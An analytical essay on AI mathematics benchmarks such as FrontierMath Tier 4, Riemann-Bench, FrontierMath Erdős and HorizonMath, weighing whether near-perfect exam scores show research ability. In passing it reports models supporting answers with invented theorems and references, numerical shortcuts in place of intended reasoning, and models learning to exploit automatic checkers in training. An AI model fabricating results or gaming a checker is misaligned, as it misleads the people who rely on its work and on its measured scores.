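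A score of 19% could be superhuman if the exam covers many fields. In a made-up example, an exam is spread evenly over ten fields, and a specialist solves 90% of the problems in her own field and 5% of the rest. She scores 13.5% overall. A model that solves 20% of the problems in every field outscores her and nine similar specialists from the other fields, though each of them would far outscore it in their own field. If the ten specialists sat the exam together, they would score at least 90%.

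Breadth alone can't explain a score of 97.6%, though. The system has to be about as good as the right specialist in nearly every field the exam covers, at least on problems with a checkable answer. It doesn't have to be better than that specialist in any of them. Each problem's author had already found the answer, so on this exam the system surpasses any one person only in the range of fields it combines and in its speed.

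### Riemann-Bench

In April 2026, a month before Google's 48%, a different exam seemed to show that models were nowhere near able to do research mathematics. The data company Surge AI had collected 25 problems from professors, graduate students and former olympiad medallists with doctorates, who drew on questions from their own research that had often taken them weeks. Two other experts had to reach the author's answer to each problem without seeing the solution. Judging by the later audit, this check was stricter than the one FrontierMath's original problems had gone through. Garre and colleagues ran each model 100 times per problem with search, programming tools and no token limit. The best two models scored 6%.

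The sample problem from Garre and colleagues concerns Hahn series, which are infinite sums of powers of a variable where the exponents can be any real numbers. The solver has to count the algebraic structures of a certain type, built from such series, that meet three conditions. A specialist estimated that this would take 40 to 50 hours. One model replaced the problem's framework with an irrelevant theory of "generalized scales", supported it with an invented classification theorem from an invented reference, and answered 2²⁹⁹, which was wrong by orders of magnitude. Garre and colleagues repeatedly saw arguments that looked like solutions but relied on invented results.

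The scores changed greatly within months. The October column below comes from Surge AI's *Riemann-bench* leaderboard, and the November column comes from the company's *Benchmarks*, which shows only the top six models.

| Model | April 2026 | Late October 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 37.6% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 33.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 27.2% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11.2% | |
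| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 69.6% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 72% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 74.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | | | 84% |

In the upper half of the table, GPT-5.2's score had risen from 2% to 37.6% by October, which is surprising for a model that was old by then. The test must have changed in some way not explained on the leaderboard. The older models are listed with high reasoning settings in October, so longer reasoning may account for part of the rise, and corrected questions may too. The number of runs also seems to have changed, since every score on both later lists is a multiple of 0.8%, which fits five attempts at each of 25 problems. Fewer attempts make a score noisier but don't push it up. Between October and November, three of the newer models gained 9 to 10 points each, about the value of two or three problems, which again looks more like a change in the test than in the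 models.

Some models were tested under both sets of conditions, so the rise can be broken down more directly than on FrontierMath. The best score in April was 6%. By October, the best of April's models had reached 37.6% and the best newer model 74.4%. About 32 points of the gain came without any new model, and about 37 came from the newer ones. The original scores of under 10% were therefore partly a result of how Surge AI had tested the models.

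Riemann-Bench is still a useful cross-check. OpenAI didn't commission it and Surge AI keeps it entirely private, yet OpenAI's models score about as well as anyone's, which makes it hard to attribute their FrontierMath results to privileged access. But Astra, which clearly leads GPT-5.6 Sol on Tier 4, is slightly behind it on both Riemann-Bench lists. The top five models in November are within four points of each other, the value of one problem.

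### How long people expected the exam to last

Garre and colleagues concluded in April that research-level mathematics remained "substantially beyond current capabilities", but by October that was out of date for their own exam. The defender of FrontierMath on the Effective Altruism Forum expected in late 2025 that Tier 4 would take about five years to saturate, but it took less than one.

In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI tried more carefully to find the limits of the models of the time. Between them, the models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious, and estimated that about 20% of the exam was probably out of reach for those models. In discussing its projections for 2030, it also said that a score of 70% seemed high compared with results at the time.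 The audit later found errors in 42% of the problems, about four times the 10% that Epoch AI had assumed. Some of the questions that had looked too hard for the models had no correct answer on file.

At least one forecast also overestimated how fast AI systems would improve. After the MIT contest, Epoch AI thought AI systems would probably clearly exceed the human range of 30–50% by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 late that year, and GPT-5.4 Pro didn't reach 50%, the top of the range, until early 2026.

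## Does solving the exam take the same abilities as research?

The people who wrote the Tier 4 questions tried to build research into them. Most were professors or postdoctoral researchers, and according to henry, each did a few weeks of research in their own field and compressed the result into one question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI once wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. If every question was written this way, premise 1 (that the exam demands the abilities research demands) would be fairly safe, at least for the part of research that comes after choosing the question.

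In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto doubted that most exam questions come about this way. He said the people who write them are busy and tend to set problems they already know how to solve, so existing techniques are enough. Some use a trick they haven't published yet, but once the paper comes out and models train on it, the question no longer tests invention. Others try to write a hard question in a field outside their own, where everything looks difficult to them, and a specialist finds it easy. His interviewer gave a counterexample, a Tier 4 contributor who spent two weeks exploring with no question in mind until one emerged.

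A commenter on *O3 scores higher on FrontierMath than the top graduate students* writes that a mathematician who finds something new and important will publish it as a paper rather than submit it as an exam question.

This is a good argument against calling a high scorer "superhuman", but a weaker one against saying it matches an ordinary research mathematician. Most research, like the exam, uses known techniques. Litt said in the same interview that most mathematicians don't have many new ideas, that a new technique may be a hundred old things put together, and that the famous theories depend on a lot of workmanlike study of examples. An exam built from known techniques could test much of what that work requires.

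The First Proof project tests AI on questions from its organisers' own unpublished research. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, who helped start it, said in February 2026 that companies often recast research questions into forms that current technology can answer (Harvard Gazette, *When you do the math, humans still rule*, 2026). Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who also helped start it, said that month that language models had become good at "made-up problems" but that he had seen no plausible example of a genuinely new idea from one (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). By June, the best model was getting six or seven of ten questions right in First Proof's second round (Howlett, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, 2026). The step from made-up problems to research questions was therefore smaller than Hairer's remark suggests, although the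 organisers had already answered the questions in their first round.

### Memorised answers and remembered mathematics

Premise 2 is that a near-perfect score reveals those abilities. The simplest alternative explanation is that the model has seen the answers. GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the problems that Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI gave no sign of this, and neither do earlier models' results. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 withheld Tier 4 problems and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI has. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in its two runs, including five that were withheld. The three results aren't independent, because one developer's successive models took the same 48 problems, and the withheld problems may just be easier. Still, the results make it hard to argue that leaked answers explain the scores.

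Even when a question is kept private, the mathematics needed to answer it may already be published. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI found in a preliminary analysis that the model had apparently located a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed.

Litt thinks mathematics exams mainly measure recall of known results when machines take them. Suppose a problem becomes easy once the solver has a certain intermediate result. A person who has never seen that result must suspect that something like it is true, work out what it should say, and then prove it or look it up. Most of the reasoning is in those steps. A model that has absorbed the literature already knows the result, so the problem may test its memory rather than its ingenuity. Litt thought that any human who scored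 as well on FrontierMath as the models of the time would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models were not.

Epoch AI's problems are rated for background (how advanced and obscure the required knowledge is), execution (how long and fiddly the work is) and creativity. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI told Litt that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored worse on problems rated high for background and execution, but no worse on those rated high for creativity. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. This could count in the models' favor, since creative problems gave them no special trouble. Burnham and Litt read it as a sign that the creativity people need for these problems isn't what makes them hard for a machine. The data fit both readings, and neither reading justifies inferring a model's creativity from its score.

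In the chess comparison, a computer plays at grandmaster level without whatever a grandmaster has, but it still wins the game. Likewise, a theorem that someone proves by remembering the right lemma is still proved. Researchers rely on memory too. Litt started thinking about one problem in 2016 and solved it in 2024, using an ingredient that other mathematicians published in 2023. He doubted that he would have recognised its relevance if he had spent the time thinking in isolation. Matching a known result to an open question is therefore part of research, and a machine trained on the whole literature should be good at it. An exam score can't show how well the machine does when the literature contains nothing close enough to the question.

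### Right answers without proofs

When only the final answer is graded, a solver can also avoid the intended reasoning by extending a pattern from small cases. Suppose the problem is to count the ways to cover a 2 × 50 board with dominoes. A short program finds 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 ways for boards of length 1 to 5. Each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it, and continuing this pattern to length 50 gives 20,365,011,074. That answer is correct, but the solver hasn't explained why the pattern continues. (The last column holds either one upright domino or the ends of two flat ones, and removing them leaves a board shorter by one or two columns.) FrontierMath's editors reject problems this easy to guess, but subtler numerical shortcuts got through.

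Jay Pantone, who works on the mathematics of counting, wrote two Tier 4 problems that GPT-5.2 Pro and earlier models solved. According to Epoch AI, he accepted the solutions as valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another contributor, whose problem was still unsolved at the time, suspected that models failed on it for a related reason, which was that they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had needed to prove it in his own research, and he thought that trying to do so would have revealed that the truth is more subtle.

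People sitting a contest have limited time, and Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* notes that the highest-scoring humans find clever shortcuts that spare them long calculations. A machine that can do the long calculation in minutes can get the same mark without finding the shortcut.

The best replies to this come from mathematicians who read the models' solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, then solved a harder version he suggested. The number theorist Ken Ono was generally favourable about a solution to his problem but found the written explanation short on rigour. GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, which was also one of Pantone's. According to henry, Pantone thought earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas this solution came close to his own. Although this is one author's verdict on one problem, it is better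 evidence for premise 2 than another correct answer would be, because it concerns how the model reached its answer.

### The model that failed school problems

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored up to 32% on FrontierMath, but that performance clearly did not carry over to proof problems for school students. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former olympiad silver medallist tested the model on problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian mathematics journal for schools that asks for proofs. He judged it about as good as the best eighth-grader in Hungary. It solved roughly 40% of the journal's second-hardest class of problems and very few of the hardest.

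One of the problems it failed was to decide whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive whole numbers so that it lands on each number exactly once and its jump lengths also include each positive whole number exactly once. The grasshopper can do this by endlessly repeating a round of four jumps. In each round, let m be the smallest number it hasn't visited. It jumps to a number N far beyond any it has visited, then back to m. If N is large enough, both jumps have lengths it has never used. Now let d be the smallest length it still hasn't used. It jumps to an even more distant number M, then to M + d. Repeating these rounds reaches every number and uses every length, with no repeats.

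The proof needs no calculation and almost no knowledge. Four ninth-graders and an eighth-grader in Hungary found a solution, while o3-mini consistently got even the yes-or-no answer wrong. A Gemini model, given the problem later, answered that the feat was impossible and that the official solution was mistaken. Its argument relied on the false assumption that the visited numbers must eventually fill nearly all of the range the grasshopper has covered. In fact, each long jump leaves the range almost empty again.

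The post attributes the difference in performance mainly to the type of problem. Its author compares FrontierMath to the AIME, an American school contest with whole-number answers. He finds that the main idea in an AIME problem is nearly always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the difficulty lies in calculating correctly at about 12 minutes a problem. He also noticed that OpenAI reported 28% for o3-mini on Tier 3, then the hardest tier, barely below its overall score. This suggested to him that about the same share of the problems in each tier needed few ideas.

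The extra reasoning time that Elliot Glazer described is also part of the explanation. In the records of the high-scoring runs, he saw the model repeatedly check and revise its reasoning until it found an approach it expressed confidence in. The o3-mini in the school test had less time for this. The post's author accepted this qualification but still couldn't tell from the score how well the better-equipped version would do on proofs.

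In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for an unofficial gold medal. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, writes in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that none of five publicly available models, including o3, produced a complete solution in a parallel test. The olympiad's president also said that his organisation could not validate the companies' methods. Even so, o3-mini's trouble with proofs was a limit of that model and of how people ran it, and other models overcame it within months. Olympiad proofs are still far from research. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal and was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians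 there".

The episode is better evidence about middling scores than about near-perfect ones. Suppose that 10 of Tier 4's 41 private problems require invention. A model that solves 13 of the 41 (32%) may have solved none of those ten, but a model that solves 40 has solved at least nine. In October 2026 the aggregator site LLM Reference listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, from a test that Epoch AI started on 29 September. A model with that score has solved all ten. A near-perfect score therefore can't be explained by the model solving only the easy problems, though the model may still have found a shortcut through a problem that would have required invention from a person.

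### Hilton's case for superhuman mathematics

Jacob Hilton, whose definition of "vastly superhuman" appeared earlier, gives a different reason to expect exam scores and research ability to rise together. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, he argues that mathematics suits this method unusually well because checking is easy and automatic. A problem can have a single correct answer, and a formal proof is either valid or invalid. Researchers needed relatively little effort to reach superhuman play in board games and video games, where success could also be scored automatically. Other obstacles remain, such as getting the system to explore and ordering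 tasks sensibly by difficulty, but he thinks these are usually easier to overcome.

He also notes that in four years AI went from struggling with primary-school arithmetic problems to winning an olympiad gold medal, and he attributes much of this progress to automatic checking.

Problems written by people aren't enough to train a system to superhuman ability, because it eventually has to learn from solutions that no person could have produced. Hilton therefore thinks two more ingredients are necessary. The first is automatic problem generation. The problems must cover most of the mathematics that people care about, and their difficulty must rise gradually enough that the system always has some it can only just solve. He thought that existing language models, with careful prompting or further training, might already be good enough to generate them.

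The second ingredient is reliable translation from informal into formal mathematics. A checker that worked only on ordinary prose would be too easy to exploit, and models tend to learn such exploits in training. A system that worked only in formal language would struggle to capture mathematicians' sense of which problems are interesting. Translation would let a system work in both. Hilton calls it basically a coding problem, which people find hard largely because it is laborious, and AI is good at laborious work. With both ingredients and enough computing power, he considered vastly superhuman mathematics a serious possibility within four to eight years of 2025.

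One reader disputed the need for formal translation, guessing that the 2025 olympiad results came from models that had learned to check informal proofs, which is also how human mathematicians have mostly improved. Hilton agreed that formal proof probably hadn't driven those results and that models could in principle improve by checking informal proofs. But he suspected that training still depended on known numerical answers or model solutions, which people can no longer write once a system surpasses them.

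None of Hilton's reasons relies on exam scores, and he says his two extra ingredients had contributed little to what models could do at the time. A reader could accept his whole forecast and still regard FrontierMath as weak evidence of research ability. Exam performance and research ability are still connected, because they have a common cause. Training on checkable answers rewards a model for trying several routes, noticing a dead end and going back, as Glazer saw o3-mini do, and searching for a proof needs the same habits. But training that checks only the answer also rewards the numerical shortcut, which is no use for proving a theorem. We would need evidence beyond the score to tell how much of it comes from each habit.

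### Months of work without an answer key

Exam candidates know that an answer exists, which researchers can't assume, and FrontierMath's instructions also specify the type of object to submit. SOOHAK, an exam by a group of 64 mathematicians, tests a small part of this difference. Alongside 340 hard problems, it has 99 that contain a contradiction or lack a necessary assumption, and a model earns credit on these only by identifying the flaw. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, no model reached 50% on the flawed problems. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on the hard problems, 30%, but did worse on the flawed ones than GLM-5, an open-weight model. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the solving rate without a matching gain in spotting flaws. Although these models are all older than Astra and a flawed question isn't the same as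 an open one, a system can evidently become better at finding answers without becoming much better at noticing when a problem has none.

In January, Litt thought the main obstacle to automating research, in mathematics as elsewhere, was how long the tasks take. He told Epoch AI that models could not do any task that takes a person six months, and that he expected them to do good mathematical research at about the time they could do software projects of that length. Mathematicians spend part of those months playing with an unfamiliar object until it becomes familiar. Litt thought models could not do this with a truly new object unless somebody trained a new model.

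Litt also found the models' abilities very uneven. They beat him at proving inequalities, where writing code helps and training data is probably plentiful. In algebraic geometry, one of his own subjects, they mostly searched the literature for the statement or something close to it, then added one or two steps of reasoning. A graduate student who knew as much would reason much further. On deep open problems, perhaps no idea a model gave him had survived a first look. When an interviewer suggested that models might saturate FrontierMath within about two years, Litt answered that this was "somehow not relevant" to the work he wanted from them, searching for interesting new examples.

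Litt thought machines might still improve. He had bet, at three-to-one odds, that by early 2030 no AI system would regularly and independently produce papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, at about $100,000 each. Those odds imply a 25% chance that a system would do so, and by January he thought that was slightly low. He had also come to consider the bet a poor test of whether machines had overtaken people, since some colleagues publish in the *Annals* far more often than he does and still couldn't replace him.

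In January 2026, he said he hadn't yet seen even sparks of some of the things high-quality research needs. That August, after OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten major open problems, he said, "It's a big deal" (quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). He was reacting to solved open problems rather than an exam score.

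### How far should a near-perfect score move a reader?

Bayes' rule gives a way to put these arguments together. Call a system research-capable if it can settle precisely stated research questions at least as often as a good mathematician who has months to work on them. Before seeing any score, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular system is research-capable, which is odds of 1 to 4. After a near-perfect score, the rule is

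new odds = old odds × (chance of the score with the ability) / (chance of the score without it).

Suppose a system capable of research would get a near-perfect score 80% of the time, since gaps in its knowledge or calculation errors might sometimes lower its score. How strongly a near-perfect score indicates research ability then depends on how often a system without that ability would get one.

| Chance of a near-perfect score without research ability | Ratio | Reader's new belief that the system is research-capable |
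|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 80% |
| 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 40% | 2 | 33% |
| 80% | 1 | 20% |

In the third row, 20 out of 100 hypothetical systems are research-capable, and 16 of those 20 get a near-perfect score. Of the other 80, 40% also get one, which is 32 systems. So 16 of the 48 high scorers, or a third, are research-capable.

Someone who thinks the questions demand research would choose the first row (5%), and someone persuaded by the chess comparison would choose the last (80%). Given the 2011 preprint, the numerical shortcuts and the ratings for creativity, 5% looks too low. But 80% seems too high, because of the results on withheld problems and the authors who recognised their own reasoning in a model's solution. Somewhere between 20% and 40% seems reasonable, which would raise this reader's estimate from 20% to between a third and a half.

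The questions shouldn't be counted as separate evidence, because if wide recall and fast calculation are enough for one of them, they are probably enough for most. Counted separately, 41 correct answers that were each 1.2 times as likely from a research-capable system would multiply the odds by 1.2⁴¹, or about 1,760. Suppose instead that any system good enough to be tested has both skills, and that the reader sees a 30% chance that they are enough for the whole exam. Then at least 24 of the 80 systems without research ability would get a near-perfect score, and the reader's belief that a system with such a score has research ability couldn't exceed 16 out of 40, or 40%. Adding another thousand questions of the same kind would not raise that limit.

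A surprising score isn't necessarily informative. In the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders at one point gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026. But the strength of a score as evidence of research ability depends on how much more likely the score is with that ability than without it. A score with an 8% chance with research ability and a 4% chance without it would be no stronger evidence than one with chances of 80% and 40%, because each is twice as likely with the ability.

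The calculation also depends on the ability in question. The exam score hardly matters for the much stronger claim that a system could settle most of the significant open problems an expert might choose, because the Erdős problems provide direct evidence. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that additional attempts with more computing raised the total to 5.

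## How did high-scoring models do on unsolved problems?

An AI company that announces a solution to an open problem rarely discloses how many other problems its system failed to solve. Terence Tao complained about this in a 2026 lecture, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that announced solutions alone don't show a success rate. Some researchers had already tried to measure one. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, a database of AI attempts on Erdős's problems in January 2026 showed a success rate of 1–2%, mostly on easier problems. George Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran a proof-searching program on 353 formalised statements of Erdős's problems and settled nine (2.5%).

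Such rates mean little unless we know how hard the problems were. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao warns that Erdős's problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem may have stayed open for fifty years only because nobody seriously tried to solve it.

### Bloom's 68 conjectures

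The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues 1,217 of Erdős's problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. From these he chose 68 conjectures he considered the most interesting and apparently difficult. He included only those whose solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the choice very personal, and seven of the 68 concern a favourite subject of his, Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum).

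These conjectures make up the exam FrontierMath Erdős. The model receives each one as a statement in Lean, the most widely used language for formal proofs, and must submit a formal proof of either the statement or its negation. It gets one attempt at each, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has programming tools and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access and no human help.

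Epoch AI ran five models. GPT-6 Astra produced two solutions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 produced none.

Problem 126, one of the two that Astra solved, is about how many primes divide at least one sum of a pair from a set of n different whole numbers. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the number of primes grows at least in proportion to log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra showed in its attempts that it grows at least in proportion to √n. For a million numbers, ignoring constants, that raises the guaranteed minimum from about 14 primes to 1,000.

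The other, problem 74, is about colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part was very nearly two-colourable. Astra proved that if the finite parts are close enough to two-colourable, three colours are enough for the whole network.

Astra also solved a third problem, Problem 1, in the same run, but Epoch AI did not count it because its true cost of $405 was over the limit. The testing program had mistakenly charged Astra at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half of Astra's, so the attempts that ran out of money had actually spent $545 to $572. If the limit had been $500, the score would have been 3 out of 68.

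Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, and its largest number is smaller. Doubling from 1 gives a set of n numbers whose largest is half of 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction reduced this to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

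Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different tools. These raised the number of solved problems to five, adding problem 1 and proofs of problems 548 and 571, each of which Astra solved in one attempt out of three. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, about three for each, and all of them failed. If Astra could solve a problem one time in three, it would still fail all three attempts about 30% of the time, since (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30. Astra may therefore have been able to solve a few more of the 63, but probably not most of them.

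### Exam scores beside open-problem scores

The table lists each model's Erdős result and its score on the corrected version of Tier 4. The Tier 4 scores of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI. The scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 come from Epoch AI's tests, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Model | Tier 4, version 2 | FrontierMath Erdős | 95% interval for the Erdős score |
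|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 2 of 68 (3%) | 1% to 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 0 of 68 | 0% to 5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0 of 68 | 0% to 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 0 of 68 | 0% to 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | 0 of 68 | 0% to 5% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, like the earlier one for Tier 4. They overlap, so on the scores alone Astra's lead could be luck. If each problem were solved by one of two equally good models, chosen at random, the same model would solve both half the time. But Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300, while the other four models solved neither. Astra is clearly better at these two problems, although this doesn't tell us much about the other 66.

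The two columns can't be read on the same scale, because people have already removed every problem they could solve from the Erdős list. A model that scores 97.6% on exams and 3% on Erdős problems therefore can't be said to do 3% of research mathematics. A system with exactly the same strengths as all living mathematicians together would solve only what they have solved, so it would score zero on any list of open problems. A score above zero means that the system solved a problem that everyone who had tried it, in some cases over decades, had failed to solve.

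No mathematician has worked under the same budget either. At $60 an hour, $300 would pay for five hours of a mathematician's time, and the 72-hour limit is less than two working weeks. A specialist given that long on one of these conjectures would almost certainly fail. Astra would therefore probably pass the Manifold market's test of beating an unaided mathematician if the problems came from Bloom's list and the limit were 72 hours. The mathematician might still do better if each had a year and a free choice of problem.

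Requiring a formal proof also lowers the models' scores, perhaps by a lot. A written proof can cite a known theorem, but in a formal proof the model must prove that theorem from scratch if it isn't yet in Lean's library. In an extreme case described by Epoch AI, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 with an 18-page written proof, and the later formal version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model that found such an argument during the exam would probably run out of money before it could formalise it. FrontierMath requires only a final answer, so part of the gap between the two columns comes from how the work is marked, not from the mathematics itself.

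Other people have since made much faster progress on the list. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to the running list that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's exam. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of hundreds of proofs earlier that month. The list counts solutions by anyone, with any budget, so its total can't be read as a score. OpenAI's release does allow a rough success rate, because the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and reported solving at least 372, or 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed which problems the model failed on.

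Seventeen solutions in under three months is still extraordinarily fast for mathematics. Suppose that mathematicians without AI would have solved half of the 68 problems over the next fifty years. At a steady rate, they would have solved about one in the first year, so the actual pace was around seventy times as fast. The fifty years is a guess, but even if the true figure were ten, the pace would be about fifteen times the human one. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) called frontier systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. The list supports that claim if it means that the field as a whole now solves such problems faster than people did without AI, but the list doesn't show that any one system can solve most of them.

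### Which problems matter

FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate collection from Epoch AI, grades unsolved problems by how much a solution would matter. Epoch AI launched it in early 2026 with 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. It gives an example at each grade:

- A moderately interesting result would be a general way to build certain networks that contain neither of two given patterns.
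- A solid result would be a family of surfaces, in an unusual number system, with as many singular points as one likes.
- A major advance would be a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of a group called M₂₃, the last of the "sporadic" simple groups for which nobody had found one.
- A breakthrough would be an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once.

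The contributors also guessed how long the most suitable mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of success. The shortest guess was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. The contributors generally warned that their guesses might be no better than noise.

The model submits an object or an algorithm rather than a formal proof, and a program written for that problem checks it. This avoids the work of formalising in Lean but limits the collection to problems with checkable answers. Some of these problems may have no answer of the required kind. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable as posed, so even a perfect system might score as low as 60%.

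In the first attempts, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve warm-up versions with known answers but did badly on the real problems. They sometimes tried numerical optimisation where a new idea was probably necessary, and sometimes recognised that a problem was open and gave up. They gave up partly because of how they were prompted. thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that, for its October release, OpenAI used a prompt telling the model to solve each problem even if it was open.

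The first solution came in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). Will Brian of UNC Charlotte, who had contributed the problem, confirmed the solution. After Epoch AI built better software for running the models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 also solved the problem, according to *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*.

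Then, on 31 July, Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. In March, it had dropped another problem after AI produced a solution, on the grounds that no solution would be publishable in its own right. Both judgements may be correct, but a problem tends to look less important once somebody has solved it. Epoch AI had published a list of caveats in advance to avoid changing its standards after the fact. The list covered human help, overlooked earlier results, brute-force computing, faulty checking programs and the bias towards checkable problems, but not the possibility that a problem was too minor.

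The July revision expanded the collection to 50 problems, and Epoch AI had counted three AI solutions by then. Two more problems were solved in August. In one, a team of three people and Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Epoch AI provisionally credited that solution to AI. It credited the other, a major advance on the M₂₃ problem, to people, because a member of the team that solved it had said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the machine's.

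In September Epoch AI stopped using only two categories and added a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably could not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve alone. It applied the label to several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions when an analysis requires a yes-or-no classification. Any total for the collection therefore depends on how one counts joint work and on which solved problems Epoch AI has since removed. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, for example, describes a solution announced that summer as only the collection's second.

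None of these solutions required a new theory. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), even the most impressive AI results up to July used known techniques. Bloom, who sits on the collection's editorial board, hopes that many of the 50 problems are hard enough to require new techniques.

### Solved and unsolved problems in one exam

The comparison between Tier 4 and the Erdős problems is flawed because the two differ in format as well as in whether anyone knows the answers. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes HorizonMath, which avoids this flaw by mixing 103 unsolved problems with ten that have known solutions. A program checks all the answers.

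A typical problem gives an integral from a physics calculation, says that its value is about 1.77425, and asks for an exact formula. GPT-5.4 Pro answered

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The checking program works out both the formula and the integral to many decimal places and accepts the formula if the first 20 agree. These two agree to 140. That isn't a proof, but agreement to 140 places by accident is hardly credible when the formula is this short.

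A model could also pass by typing in the decimal places, or by rewriting the integral in another form for the computer to evaluate. Wang and colleagues therefore show the model only a few digits and use a language model to reject answers that break the rules. That check rejected 43 of GPT-5.4 Pro's answers that had matched numerically, and only eight answers counted.

| Model | Problems with known solutions | Unsolved problems |
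|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 7 of 10 | 6 of 103 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 of 10 | 3 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | 0 of 103 |

The models that did better on problems with known answers also did better on unsolved ones, though their success rates were far lower on the unsolved problems (6% against 70% for the best model). Four models are too few to establish a trend, and stronger models tend to be better at everything. Still, a closed-answer score evidently gives some information about how a model will do on open problems of the same kind.

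Wang and colleagues also grade the unsolved problems by difficulty. They expected problems at the lowest grade to need only known techniques, those at the middle grade to need significant new insights, and those at the top grade to need major breakthroughs. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three problems, all at the lowest grade. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the same three and three more at the middle grade. No model solved any at the top grade. The grades are the judgement of Wang and colleagues, so the middle-grade problems that GPT-5.6 Sol solved may have needed less insight than they expected.

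### First Proof

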